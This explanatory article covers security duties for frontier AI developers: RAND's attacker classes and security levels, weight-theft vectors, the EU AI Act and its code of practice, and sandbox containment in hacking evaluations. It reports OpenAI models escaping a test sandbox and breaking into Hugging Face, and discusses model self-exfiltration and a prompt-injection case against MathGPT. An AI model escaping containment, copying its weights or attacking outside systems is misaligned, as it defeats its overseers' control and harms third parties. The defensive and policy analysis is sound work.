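# Security requirements for frontier AI development: protecting model weights and testing environments under general safety duties

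## What is protected, and how a general duty becomes a specific requirement

Security requirements for frontier AI development are rules, some of them law and many of them voluntary, on how companies should protect the most capable general-purpose AI models and the environments in which they test them. The companies that train these models are called frontier developers. A model is stored as a very large file of numbers, which a thief can copy. The testing environment consists of the computers, networks and supporting services that staff use to find out what a new model can do. A model can reach, and sometimes attack, other people's systems from this environment.

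Legislators have mostly written general duties, which set a standard without listing the measures a developer must take. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, in force since August 2025, companies whose models carry "systemic risk" (in practice, the most advanced models on the European market) must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Article 55 does not specify whether to encrypt a disk or how fast data may leave the network. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that rely mainly on disclosure. Anyone who wants to know which security measures a developer must install has to infer them.

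### Model weights and why theft is permanent

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that changes in training and helps determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Before training, the weights do nothing useful, and finding good values for them is the expensive part. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes).

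That gap makes theft attractive. RAND found that, besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of the network before training), which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The architecture is also much harder to keep secret, since many employees need to know it and an engineer can leave with it memorized. Weights are easier to defend because they run to terabytes and most people who use a model need only its answers, not access to the file.

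A stolen copy of a model's weights lacks most of the developer's safeguards, because the filters on requests and answers, the account checks and the monitoring for misuse all run on the developer's own servers. The copy does retain the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can remove those refusals with a little further training. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, lists this kind of fine-tuning attack among the pressures that safeguards should withstand.

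Security specialists call the unauthorised copying of data out of a system exfiltration. Because the original stays in place, a thief could take and misuse weights without anyone knowing, as SecurityWeek pointed out. Discovering the theft would not help much, because a company cannot change stolen weights as it can a stolen password. Even if it trains a new model, the old one still works for the thief and anyone the thief has passed it to. By 2024, RAND could point to at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

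### Testing with the safeguards off

Before releasing a model, developers run capability evaluations, which test what the model can do, to decide which safeguards it needs. One such evaluation, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI said in an August 2026 technical report that it ran ExploitGym without the filters that stop its released models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity, because it wanted to estimate the most the model could do.

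If a model declines to write an attack, the tester cannot tell whether it is unable or unwilling, and a criminal who later gets round the refusals could use an ability the test missed. The European Commission's chapter follows the same logic. It says testers should put at least as much effort into drawing out a model's abilities as the relevant misusers would, and should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not been trained to refuse. It also tells developers to consider the security risk this access creates and secure the evaluation accordingly.

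A good hacking evaluation combines a capable model that does not refuse, an instruction to break into something, and the tools to do it. The barrier between this combination and everyone else's computers is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep code or a model from affecting anything outside it.

Sandboxes are rarely sealed. OpenAI wanted its agents (models that work through many steps with tools) to have a usable computer, including a command line and, for some tasks, a browser. Some tasks also required extra software, which the company supplied through an internal service so that agents would not contact public sites directly. Each of these openings is a possible way out. Some testers also allow internet access on purpose. OpenAI (2026) reported that the UK government's AI Security Institute did so in July 2026 so that agents could find their own tools and work under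 conditions closer to a real attacker's. That same month, OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox during testing at the company and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

All of this is internal use, which the public does not see. Internal use means a developer's own use of a model, including testing, before or without public release. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect that the models developers run internally will usually be more capable than the ones they sell, and note that these models may run with fewer safeguards. If they are right, a rule that takes effect on the day of release would not cover some of the most dangerous weeks.

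### Two directions of protection

A frontier developer's security therefore has to stop outsiders from reaching the model and stop the model from reaching them. A developer who has done one has not necessarily done the other, even though engineers use some of the same equipment for both.

Egress controls limit what data may leave a network, where it may go and how fast. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has described how a limit on speed turns the size of the weights into an advantage for the defender. One terabyte takes about 13 minutes to leave over a ten-gigabit connection, but more than eleven days at one megabyte per second, which gives the company time to notice the unusual traffic and block it. The same limit would hardly slow a model that attacked somebody else's website, because the attack may need only a few kilobytes of text, and even 50 kilobytes would leave in a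 twentieth of a second.

A sandbox with no internet connection keeps a model under test from reaching outside servers. Usually, though, only the model's commands run inside the sandbox, and the weights are stored on other machines. The sandbox therefore doesn't stop an employee with access to those machines from copying the weights.

Some controls help both to prevent theft and to contain the model. For example, allowing data to travel only to a short list of approved addresses makes it harder for a thief to steal the weights and for a model to escape. Theft and escape also overlap when a model copies its own weights to an outside machine. The European Commission's chapter covers this case by defining exfiltration to include copying by the model itself. It also counts AI models among possible "insider threats", a term that security staff normally reserve for people with legitimate access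 who steal, leak or sabotage.

No single control is reliable enough to do either job alone, so the principle of defence in depth calls for several independent layers, so that the failure of one does not open the whole system. After the July break-in, OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs overlapping controls across prevention, detection and mitigation, and that nobody should assume any one control is fully robust. Independence matters more than the number of layers. Suppose that each of three layers fails against one attack in ten. If the failures are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets through all three. If all three layers depend on the same administrator password, an attacker who has it gets through all of them, and the second and third add very little protection.

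### How a general duty acquires content

"Adequate" could mean any of this or none of it. A developer, regulator or judge who has to interpret the word can draw on several kinds of material, which differ considerably in legal force.

The articles of an EU law are binding. The recitals, numbered explanations that precede the articles, guide their interpretation but create no obligations of their own. *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act gives more detail on what "adequate" protection means. Protection should take account of accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks and model theft. Developers could provide it by securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, for instance through cyber and physical access controls. The wording reflects the difference in legal force, since the article uses "shall" and the recital uses "could be facilitated". Read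 with the recital, the article would leave no defence for a developer that left its weights on an open server, but a developer would run little risk by choosing a different access system from its competitors'.

Official codes are more detailed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety and security chapter of the EU's code as the clearest account yet of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. Signing the code is voluntary, but it carries more weight than ordinary advice because the EU AI Act lets developers rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission and the member states have confirmed that this code is adequate for that purpose. A developer that follows neither a code nor an official European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. The Commission has had enforcement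 powers since 2 August 2026, the date given in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The limit on outgoing data is several steps of inference away from the general duty. Article 55 requires adequate protection of the model. Recital 115 mentions theft and the securing of weights. The European Commission's chapter sets the objective of reducing the risk of exfiltration, and gives output rate limiting as one method. Anthropic has built such a limit. Each step is reasonable, but no binding text requires a developer to install one. A company that signed the code could use another method if it achieved the same objective and the company justified the choice.

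Technical standards and industry practice supplement the codes. Once the EU publishes a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, a developer that meets it is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. Other technical documents don't create this presumption. RAND (2024) stressed, when announcing its study grading security by the strongest attacker a developer could withstand, that the benchmarks were guidelines and not part of any compliance regime. They have still moved closer to one, because developers that sign the EU code must tell regulators how far their security aligns with relevant standards or guidance, and the code gives RAND's study as an example.

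The standard can also shift as developers' practice changes, without any new document. The European Commission's chapter defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of such models accept as best at a given time, and "state of the art" as the forefront beyond that. If one laboratory pioneers a measure, its rivals may later have to explain why they don't use it.

A developer's published promises ordinarily do little more than persuade customers and regulators, but a California statute makes some of them binding. A developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish, implement and "comply with" a safety framework that describes how it assesses severe risks and which safeguards it applies. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company secures unreleased weights against modification or transfer "by internal or external parties"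 and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A materially false statement about compliance with the framework is also a violation, unless the company made it reasonably and in good faith. The statute specifies which subjects the framework must cover but lets the company choose the level of security, which gives any cautious lawyer a reason to keep the wording loose.

After someone has been harmed, a court applying a standard of reasonable care asks whether a careful developer would have foreseen the danger, and what that developer would then have done. The duty applies from the start, but nobody learns its exact content until afterwards. Earlier incidents matter a great deal, because a risk that was speculative last year is hard to call unforeseeable once it has been in the news. The facts that Arnold and Llerena found missing from the public record after the Hugging Face break-in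 included whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether OpenAI had adequately secured the testing environment. They wanted the answers for policymakers, but a claimant's lawyer would start with the same questions. California's legislators used similar language in their act's opening findings, which create no duty but say that safety will partly depend on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

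### A hacking test

In a hypothetical example, a developer has just trained a new model and wants to measure how well it can hack. Its staff prepare a version with refusals disabled. They give it several hundred tasks, each of which involves finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and let agents running on the model work for days inside a sandbox. Some tasks need software packages from the public internet. An outside testing firm will run further evaluations on its own machines, and the developer will connect the model to them without handing over the weights. The developer has not released any version of the model and may never release this one.

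A developer under a general duty to provide "adequate" protection has to work out what it must secure. A copy of the model without refusals would be more useful to a criminal than the finished product, so adequate protection may mean giving fewer people access to that copy than to the others. Perhaps the sandbox should have no outside connection at all, even if that makes the test less realistic and the result less useful. It is unclear how far the developer is responsible for a sandbox that belongs to the testing firm. If the model escapes and damages a third party's server, somebody will have to decide whether duties written largely with released products in mind applied to the test at all.

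## 2023 to 2024: voluntary promises and RAND's five security levels

Some frontier developers promised to protect their model weights before any law required it. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). The companies promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, according to the text reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies to manage the risks*. They agreed to treat these weights as "core intellectual property", limit access to people "whose job function requires" it, and run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, consistent with how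 they protected their most valuable trade secrets.

Almost all of the promise's key terms are open to interpretation. Each company decides whose job requires access, so it could give access to ten people or a thousand and still keep the promise. The insider programme only has to match how the company protects its other secrets, so the standard is lowest for companies that protect those secrets poorly. The promise also doesn't specify which attackers a company must keep out. A company could honour the wording by preparing for either hobbyists or a foreign intelligence service, which require very different defences. ASIS International's *Major Tech Companies Commit to Voluntarily Regulate Development of AI* reported that the signatories also agreed to release weights only intentionally and after considering the security risks. However, the signatories didn't define when a risk is too high.

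Nobody could enforce the commitments. Paul Scharre, director of studies at the think tank CNAS, called them a valuable first step that had to lead to binding regulation, in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed another set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Mistral of France, Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. The security clause hardly changed, again committing signatories to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards for unreleased weights. The main addition was a promise to publish a safety framework in which each company would set its own thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless "adequately mitigated". To keep either promise, a company still had to work out which attackers it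 was defending against and what that defence would require.

### Five classes of attacker

At the end of the same month, RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study of weight theft. The study first sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), according to their skill, time, money and existing equipment.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time for one operation | Budget |
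|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
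| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion |

Insiders fit awkwardly into this scheme because a disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate but already has a login. RAND grouped the two because robust protection against either costs about the same, even though the necessary measures only partly overlap.

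Despite the size of the budget for an OC4 operation, RAND estimates that the leading states can each mount more than 100 a year, while reserving the largest class of operation for a handful of targets.

### Thirty-eight ways to reach the weights

The study then lists 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, in nine categories. The researchers included a method if they had evidence that somebody had used it in the real world. Without such evidence, they included it if several experts said that secret cases existed, or if most of the experts who commented on it thought it was new but likely to work. The table gives one example from each category, with its feasibility score for each of the five attacker classes. Scores run from 1, a chance of success of up to 20%, to 5, a chance of more than 80%, in steps of 20 percentage points.

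| Category (number of vectors) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker (a "zero-day") | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials (4) | Tricking an employee into helping | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control (4) | Flaws in the access software's code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
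| Bypassing the main defences (3) | Extra, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Existing flaws in machine-learning software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical access (7) | Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Supply chain (3) | Tampering with outside code that the company uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
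| Human intelligence (5) | Bribing or persuading staff | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

RAND used the machine-learning row to explain the scale to the press. An amateur has a less than 20% chance of finding and exploiting such a flaw, and a leading state has a more than 80% chance. Companies may find the middle of the row more worrying, since a crime syndicate already has a 60 to 80% chance.

These numbers are based on estimates from 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies and most of the others specialists in government or industry security. The researchers interviewed the experts, sent tentative scores back for correction, and then held workshops where the experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers describe each score as a "center of mass" of opinion and not a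 mathematical average. They overruled experts only when documented cases contradicted them, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out.

A score is the chance that one operation succeeds at one step against an average technology company with basic defences. The step counts as a success if it helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several more obstacles remain, so the 5 for a leading state does not mean it has an 80% chance of stealing the model. However, attackers can try more than once. If ten independent attempts each have a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is about 89%.

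RAND also used the scores to help assign defences to security levels. It first placed each measure against a given attack vector in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. A professional hacker scores 2 for exploiting flaws in machine-learning software, so defences against such attacks start at the second level. Only the strongest states score above 1 for a military takeover of the data centre. The researchers then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because measures interact and some do not counter any single vector.

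### What SL1 to SL5 require

The five security levels match the five attacker classes, so a system at SL3 can probably withstand an OC3 operation. For each level, RAND wrote a benchmark listing the minimum measures that it thought would stop the matching attacker class, and each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it.

A company reaches SL1 more or less by using modern commercial software and a reputable cloud provider. It encrypts the weights, logs who opens them, asks staff for a second login factor and installs updates within about two weeks. RAND considered this unreliable against all but the most trivial attackers. At SL2, the company applies the security industry's ordinary good practice everywhere. The weights stay on servers, not laptops, employees log in with physical security keys, an accredited outside firm tests the defences, and qualified staff are on call day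 and night. The SL2 benchmark is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND counted them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

At SL3, the company must assume that an attacker already has something unexpected, such as an employee's access or a zero-day. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The security team must have at least two dozen members or 5% of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. The company also needs two independent layers of defence, which RAND defines as layers that would each hold even if every other one had failed completely. Testers attack the layers separately, and if one fails, the company must treat the system's security as having failed. The number of layers rises to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, since a state may have dozens of zero-days to use.

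At SL4, security starts to interfere seriously with the work. The company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It keeps the weights on physically separate machines, bans phones nearby, and employs about 100 security staff, at least ten of whom have first-hand experience of capable state attackers. The security team can veto important product decisions. RAND thought popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict SL4 review because they depend on so much other code.

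Nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. Its benchmark includes a completely isolated network, armed guards, a rule that no one works on the system alone, and a limit of 50 gigabytes a month on data leaving the network by any means. A model that serves customers can't operate under those conditions, so RAND proposed a new kind of hardware that would store the weights and answer requests but be unable to output the weights. The researchers knew of no such device. They expected developers to need help from national security agencies, and left much engineering detail to the control lists that followed in 2026.

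### The measures RAND put first

Few companies were going to implement all of this at once. RAND picked out a short list of urgent measures, none widely used at the time, and estimated that developers could introduce most of them within about a year.

Keeping fewer copies of the weights reduces the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy, and it may be one the security team doesn't know about. A researcher might put the weights on another server for an experiment and forget them there, or files from an earlier stage of training might stay on a disk. RAND's examples from other industries include Uber, which kept backups of user data in a less secure environment where attackers found them.

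The controls against this vector show how the levels build up. At SL2 a company may have several copies, but each must be on a protected server, and the company either blocks unauthorised copying or regularly searches its network for stray files. At SL3 the weights are in a few centrally managed places, employees cannot copy them on their own, and every new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. At SL4 each copy is in a physically separate setup, and the hardware limits the total data that can leave over all connections, for example to 5% of the size of the weights per year.

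For a one-terabyte model, that limit is 50 gigabytes a year, so stealing the whole file would take 20 years. But a thief might need only a compressed or partial copy. RAND advised developers who set such limits to assume an effective size at least ten times smaller, which reduces the time to two years or less.

The SL3 benchmark limits how many people can access the weights. Up to 20 people may copy them, up to 50 may work directly with them on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them with limited output. This was one of the points the experts disagreed on most. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary or would harm research too much.

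**Hardened interfaces.** Part of that dispute goes away if people can use the weights without being able to read them. RAND described three ways to do this. Staff can use only functions that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts and returns text. They can run any code in an environment that caps its output. Or they can have unrestricted access in a closed room, on computers with no outside connection, where guards stop storage devices from going in or out.

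The first option is hard to implement, because someone can call even a function that returns a single weight repeatedly until they have the whole model. Much of the software that researchers used for debugging and for studying how models work met none of the three conditions, because it needed full access.

RAND's illustrative figures for capping output are also inconsistent. It suggested limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights per year, or ten gigabytes for a one-terabyte model. It also suggested allowing each researcher one gigabyte per month, with a ceiling of, for example, 50 accounts. If everyone used the full allowance, 600 gigabytes would leave in a year, 60 times the annual limit.

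**Insider-threat programmes** at SL3 include background checks on all staff, extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, and an easy way to report suspicions. RAND cited a US Department of Defense study which found that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

Employees' loyalty offers limited protection, because a spy can hide his purpose. He can pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company too secretive, or as an ally to one who wants AI development to slow down. For SL4, RAND recommended a vetting programme comparable to the one the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons.

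**Confidential computing.** Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them inside a sealed part of the hardware. In RAND's version, the key never leaves that part, which runs only approved code and outputs only the model's answers. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but recognised that the technology was immature for AI chips. The chips available in mid-2024 did not protect the sealed part against someone with physical access to the machine.

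**Outside red-teaming.** A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf. SL2 requires a fairly basic test. SL3 requires the company to hire an elite team, pay it enough to attempt complicated attacks, and give it the system's design, its code and an employee's login, so it can also simulate an attack by an insider. At SL4 the team needs a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

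### How much weight the estimates can bear

The scores are least reliable for attacks by states, where the stakes are highest. Experts largely agreed about amateurs, professionals and syndicates, but much less about states. Some thought that the SL3 benchmark would already stop everybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND reported a "heated debate" about limits on outgoing data. One side considered them extremely useful at little cost, and the other considered them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Opinions on whether an outsider could reconstruct the weights from a model's answers ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

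Even the number of attack vectors that only states can carry out is unsettled. It is eight in the body of the study, "about a dozen" in the summary, and nine when counted from the published scores. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, but it is a reason not to treat the table as a measurement.

The scores are more likely to be too low than too high. States rarely publicise their successful attacks, and several national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of the most sophisticated attacks they knew of had never become public. The attacker classes are also defined by human labour and 2024 prices. In the later essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expected AI models to increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. A lone professional with a good model may now be able to do some of what RAND attributed to a team of ten. If so, the SL2 benchmark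 protects against fewer people than it did when RAND wrote it.

The benchmarks are only guidelines. The scale lets a regulator and a company discuss how strong a defence is in the same terms, but RAND declined to say which models need which level. That depends on what a model can do and on whether others can already get the same capability elsewhere. Developers such as Google DeepMind later chose levels for their own models in their safety frameworks.

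### The model as attacker

In each of the 38 vectors, the attacker is a person or an organisation that wants the weights. None covers a model that acts on its own initiative. The two closest vectors both start with a human using the model as a tool. In "prompt-triggered code execution", an attacker words a request so that a model that can run code does something its owner did not intend. RAND's example is MathGPT, an application that used OpenAI's GPT-3 to turn users' maths questions into code. An attacker got it to write code that exposed private application settings. The vector on flaws in machine-learning software also covers cases where a model's output triggers a flaw in another system because nobody checked the output.

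This follows from the study's scope. RAND focused on preventing the theft of weights and did not address misuse of a model through its normal interface or attempts to tamper with the model. It considered five settings in which a model needs protection, which did not include capability evaluation: training, research, internal deployment, public access, and use on another organisation's premises.

A few of the controls would still help to contain a model. At SL4, the company places a test program among the protected machines, and the program tries to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. If it succeeds, a model could get out the same way. The SL4 benchmark also restricts which applications may run, "especially for sandboxes", though RAND's concern was malicious or vulnerable software getting in. The SL3 benchmark, however, has no rule on whether a sandbox used for a hacking evaluation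 may connect to the internet.

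## 2024 to 2025: what the EU AI Act's duties imply for weights and testing environments

About two weeks after RAND published its study, on 13 June 2024, the EU's lawmakers signed the AI Act. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2024/1689* (2024). RAND's researchers had listed controls. The lawmakers instead wrote four duties for developers of the most advanced models, in Article 55(1). Three of them bear on security:

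- Under point (a), developers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harmful things.
- Under point (b), they must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks "at Union level", including the sources of those risks, that may stem from the development, the sale or the use of the model.
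- Under point (d), they must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

Point (c) covers the reporting of serious incidents.

Point (b) covers risks the model poses to others, whereas point (d) covers protection of the model itself. Point (b) is also the only one of the four that mentions development. A requirement to contain a model during a test is therefore much easier to derive from (b) than from (d), even though a sandbox looks like a cybersecurity measure. Recital 115 of the EU AI Act extends the cybersecurity duty over "the entire model lifecycle", which would include testing, but only "if appropriate".

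### Who has these duties, and since when

The duties apply to companies whose general-purpose models carry systemic risk. The act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Under Article 51, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a model normally qualifies once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), so regulators don't have to prove the risk for each model. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

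A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan the computing for a large training run in advance, so the notice may be due before the model is finished. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission decides.

The AI Act's duties also apply to models that a company uses only in its own products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into an AI system and then offers that system to others or puts it into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk. It is less clear whether a model counts if it has so far been used only in tests, and the act's exemption for research and testing before release became the subject of a dispute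 in 2026.

The Commission can already enforce Article 55 against new models. For models that were on the market before the article began to apply in August 2025, enforcement begins only in August 2027, as AICEP's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reported.

The EU's Digital Omnibus, which amended the act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It postponed the main duties for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the wording of Article 55.

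### The attackers a signatory must plan for

Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Independent experts wrote it, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups.

A company that signs must first set a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its defences are meant to stop. The 2023 White House commitments did not specify this. The company must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities when setting the goal. The goal must cover at least insiders, "non-state external threats" and any other attackers the company expects.

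The chapter defines non-state outsiders the same way RAND defines its third class of attacker, the ten-person OC3 team, except that it gives the budget in euros and puts insiders in a separate category. So a signatory has to plan for at least the attacker that RAND's SL3 benchmark was written to stop.

The chapter does not name states, covering them only as "other expected threat actors", and each company decides which actors it expects. A developer of one of the world's most capable models could still claim to expect no state attackers, but it would find that hard to explain given RAND's estimate of how many operations the leading states can mount.

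### The security measures

The chapter's security appendix has five parts. Each pairs objectives with measures, which a company may replace with equivalents.

| Part | Main measures |
|---|---|
| General security | Login with several factors; "zero trust" networks, where being on the company network gives nobody automatic access; email filters; rules on portable storage; regular updates |
| Stored weights | A register of every device and location that holds a copy; alerts when someone copies weights to an unmanaged device; encryption of at least 256-bit strength, with the keys in a security chip; decryption only into temporary memory; confidential computing "as appropriate"; restricted and inspected data centres |
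| Interfaces | Access only for approved people and programs, reviewed at least every six months; security reviews of software that can reach the weights; limits on the rate of output; fewer people with access through unhardened interfaces |
| Insiders | Background checks on staff and contractors who might reach the weights; training in how to recognise and report threats; sandboxes around models; checks of training data for tampering |
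| Assurance | Frequent red-teaming; outside reviews where the company's own expertise is inadequate; rewards for outsiders who find flaws; integrity tests of staff; intrusion detection on all networks and devices; a team that responds to alerts |

The second and third parts cover "unreleased" parameters. A model under test falls squarely within them, since its developer has not published the weights.

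Many of these measures resemble RAND's but omit its numbers. For example, the European Commission's chapter requires signatories to limit how many people have unhardened access but lets them choose the number. The rule on outgoing data has no figure either, so a company could comply by setting a limit so high that it would barely hinder a thief. Outside reviews are required only if the company lacks the expertise, whereas RAND recommended an accredited outside firm from SL2 upwards.

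A signatory must therefore defend against roughly the SL3 attacker, but with a shorter and vaguer list of measures. The measures in the appendix are only a minimum, and the company must still meet its Security Goal. If it carried out all of them and a ten-person team could still steal the weights, it would not have kept its commitment. Companies may also phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable, which is sensible for an early training run but gives a slow company an excuse for delay.

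### What the sandbox is for

The European Commission's chapter mentions sandboxes once, in the part on insiders, and gives virtual machines and the isolation of running code as examples. The stated objective is to reduce the risk of "model self-exfiltration", meaning that a model accesses its own weights in secure storage or transfers them out.

This objective is narrow. Suppose a sandbox has an open internet connection but no route to the servers that store the weights. The company has met the objective because a model inside the sandbox cannot copy itself, but that model could still break into a hospital's computers.

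The chapter's instruction to secure evaluations has a similar limit, because the danger it mentions is to "model security". An engineer would probably take this to mean a tester leaking the model. The phrase "appropriate security measures for the evaluations" is broad enough to include containment, and the chapter's rule that every measure should be read in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk favours this broad reading. But the instruction does not explicitly require preventing the model from reaching outside systems.

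### Exceptions

A model is exempt from all the chapter's security commitments if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing the exempt model would give a thief little that he could not get for free. The exemption rarely applies to a frontier developer's newest model, but it may cover older ones.

The exemption makes less sense for testing environments. A model can be slightly worse than the best downloadable model and still be good enough to break into a badly defended server. If the company tests it with its refusals turned off, the danger to others is the same whether or not anybody would bother to steal it. The exemption removes the sandbox requirement along with the encryption requirement because the drafters treated both as protection against theft. But it exists only in the code of practice, not in Article 55(1)(d), so the developer of an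 exempt model must still have "adequate" security, though it can argue that very little is adequate.

The commitments also end when the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Small companies get simpler reporting rules but no general exemption from the security measures.

### What signing changes

Signing the EU's code of practice changes how a company shows that it meets the duties in Article 55, but not the duties themselves. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not on the list, so it has to satisfy the Commission in some other way for any model covered by Article 55.

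Signing the code gives only limited legal protection. According to the chapter's statement of objectives, following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Recital 41 of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) likewise describes codes as having "limited legal effect" and no presumption of conformity. The Commission could therefore accept that a signatory followed the chapter and still find its security inadequate, especially after a serious break-in.

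Until July 2026, the Commission could formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. The Omnibus also removed this power, which could have made the code more important. The Commission kept its power under Article 41 to write "common specifications" for the Article 55 duties if the European standards bodies refuse to produce a standard, miss the deadline or deliver an unsuitable one, and no standard is expected. A developer that departed from these specifications would have to show that its own solution was at least equivalent. The Commission could use the specifications to set a precise rule on, for example, internet access during hacking tests without asking Parliament for a new law.

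The chapter has influence beyond its signatories. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, drew mainly on it for a template safety framework that any company may copy (METR, 2025). CSET thought the chapter might indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

### From a duty to test to a duty to contain

Neither the act nor the code explicitly requires developers to keep a model under test away from other people's computers. The case for such a requirement is roughly that the law requires tests, tests with the safeguards off create risks to outsiders, and developers must mitigate risks that stem from development, so they must contain the tests. Only some of these steps are explicit in the text.

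Article 55(1)(a) requires testing. Recital 114, as quoted in DATUREX's *Recital 114*, adds that evaluation is necessary "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", so a developer cannot put off all testing until customers have the model.

The article does not mention hacking or switching off safeguards, but the European Commission's chapter covers both. Every signatory must assess four risks: cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also give testers, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which can mean one that does not refuse requests. A company that has not signed could say that it tests only the finished product, but it would then have to explain how this reflects the state of the art when its competitors test with refusals switched off.

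**Such tests create risks.** This factual claim is hard to dispute, and the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 removed most of the doubt. The chapter lists possible sources of systemic risk, including access to tools, a low level of human oversight, the ability to evade that oversight and "lack of appropriate infrastructure security". A hacking test in a sandbox that doesn't fully contain the model can combine all four, and point (b) expressly covers sources of risk.

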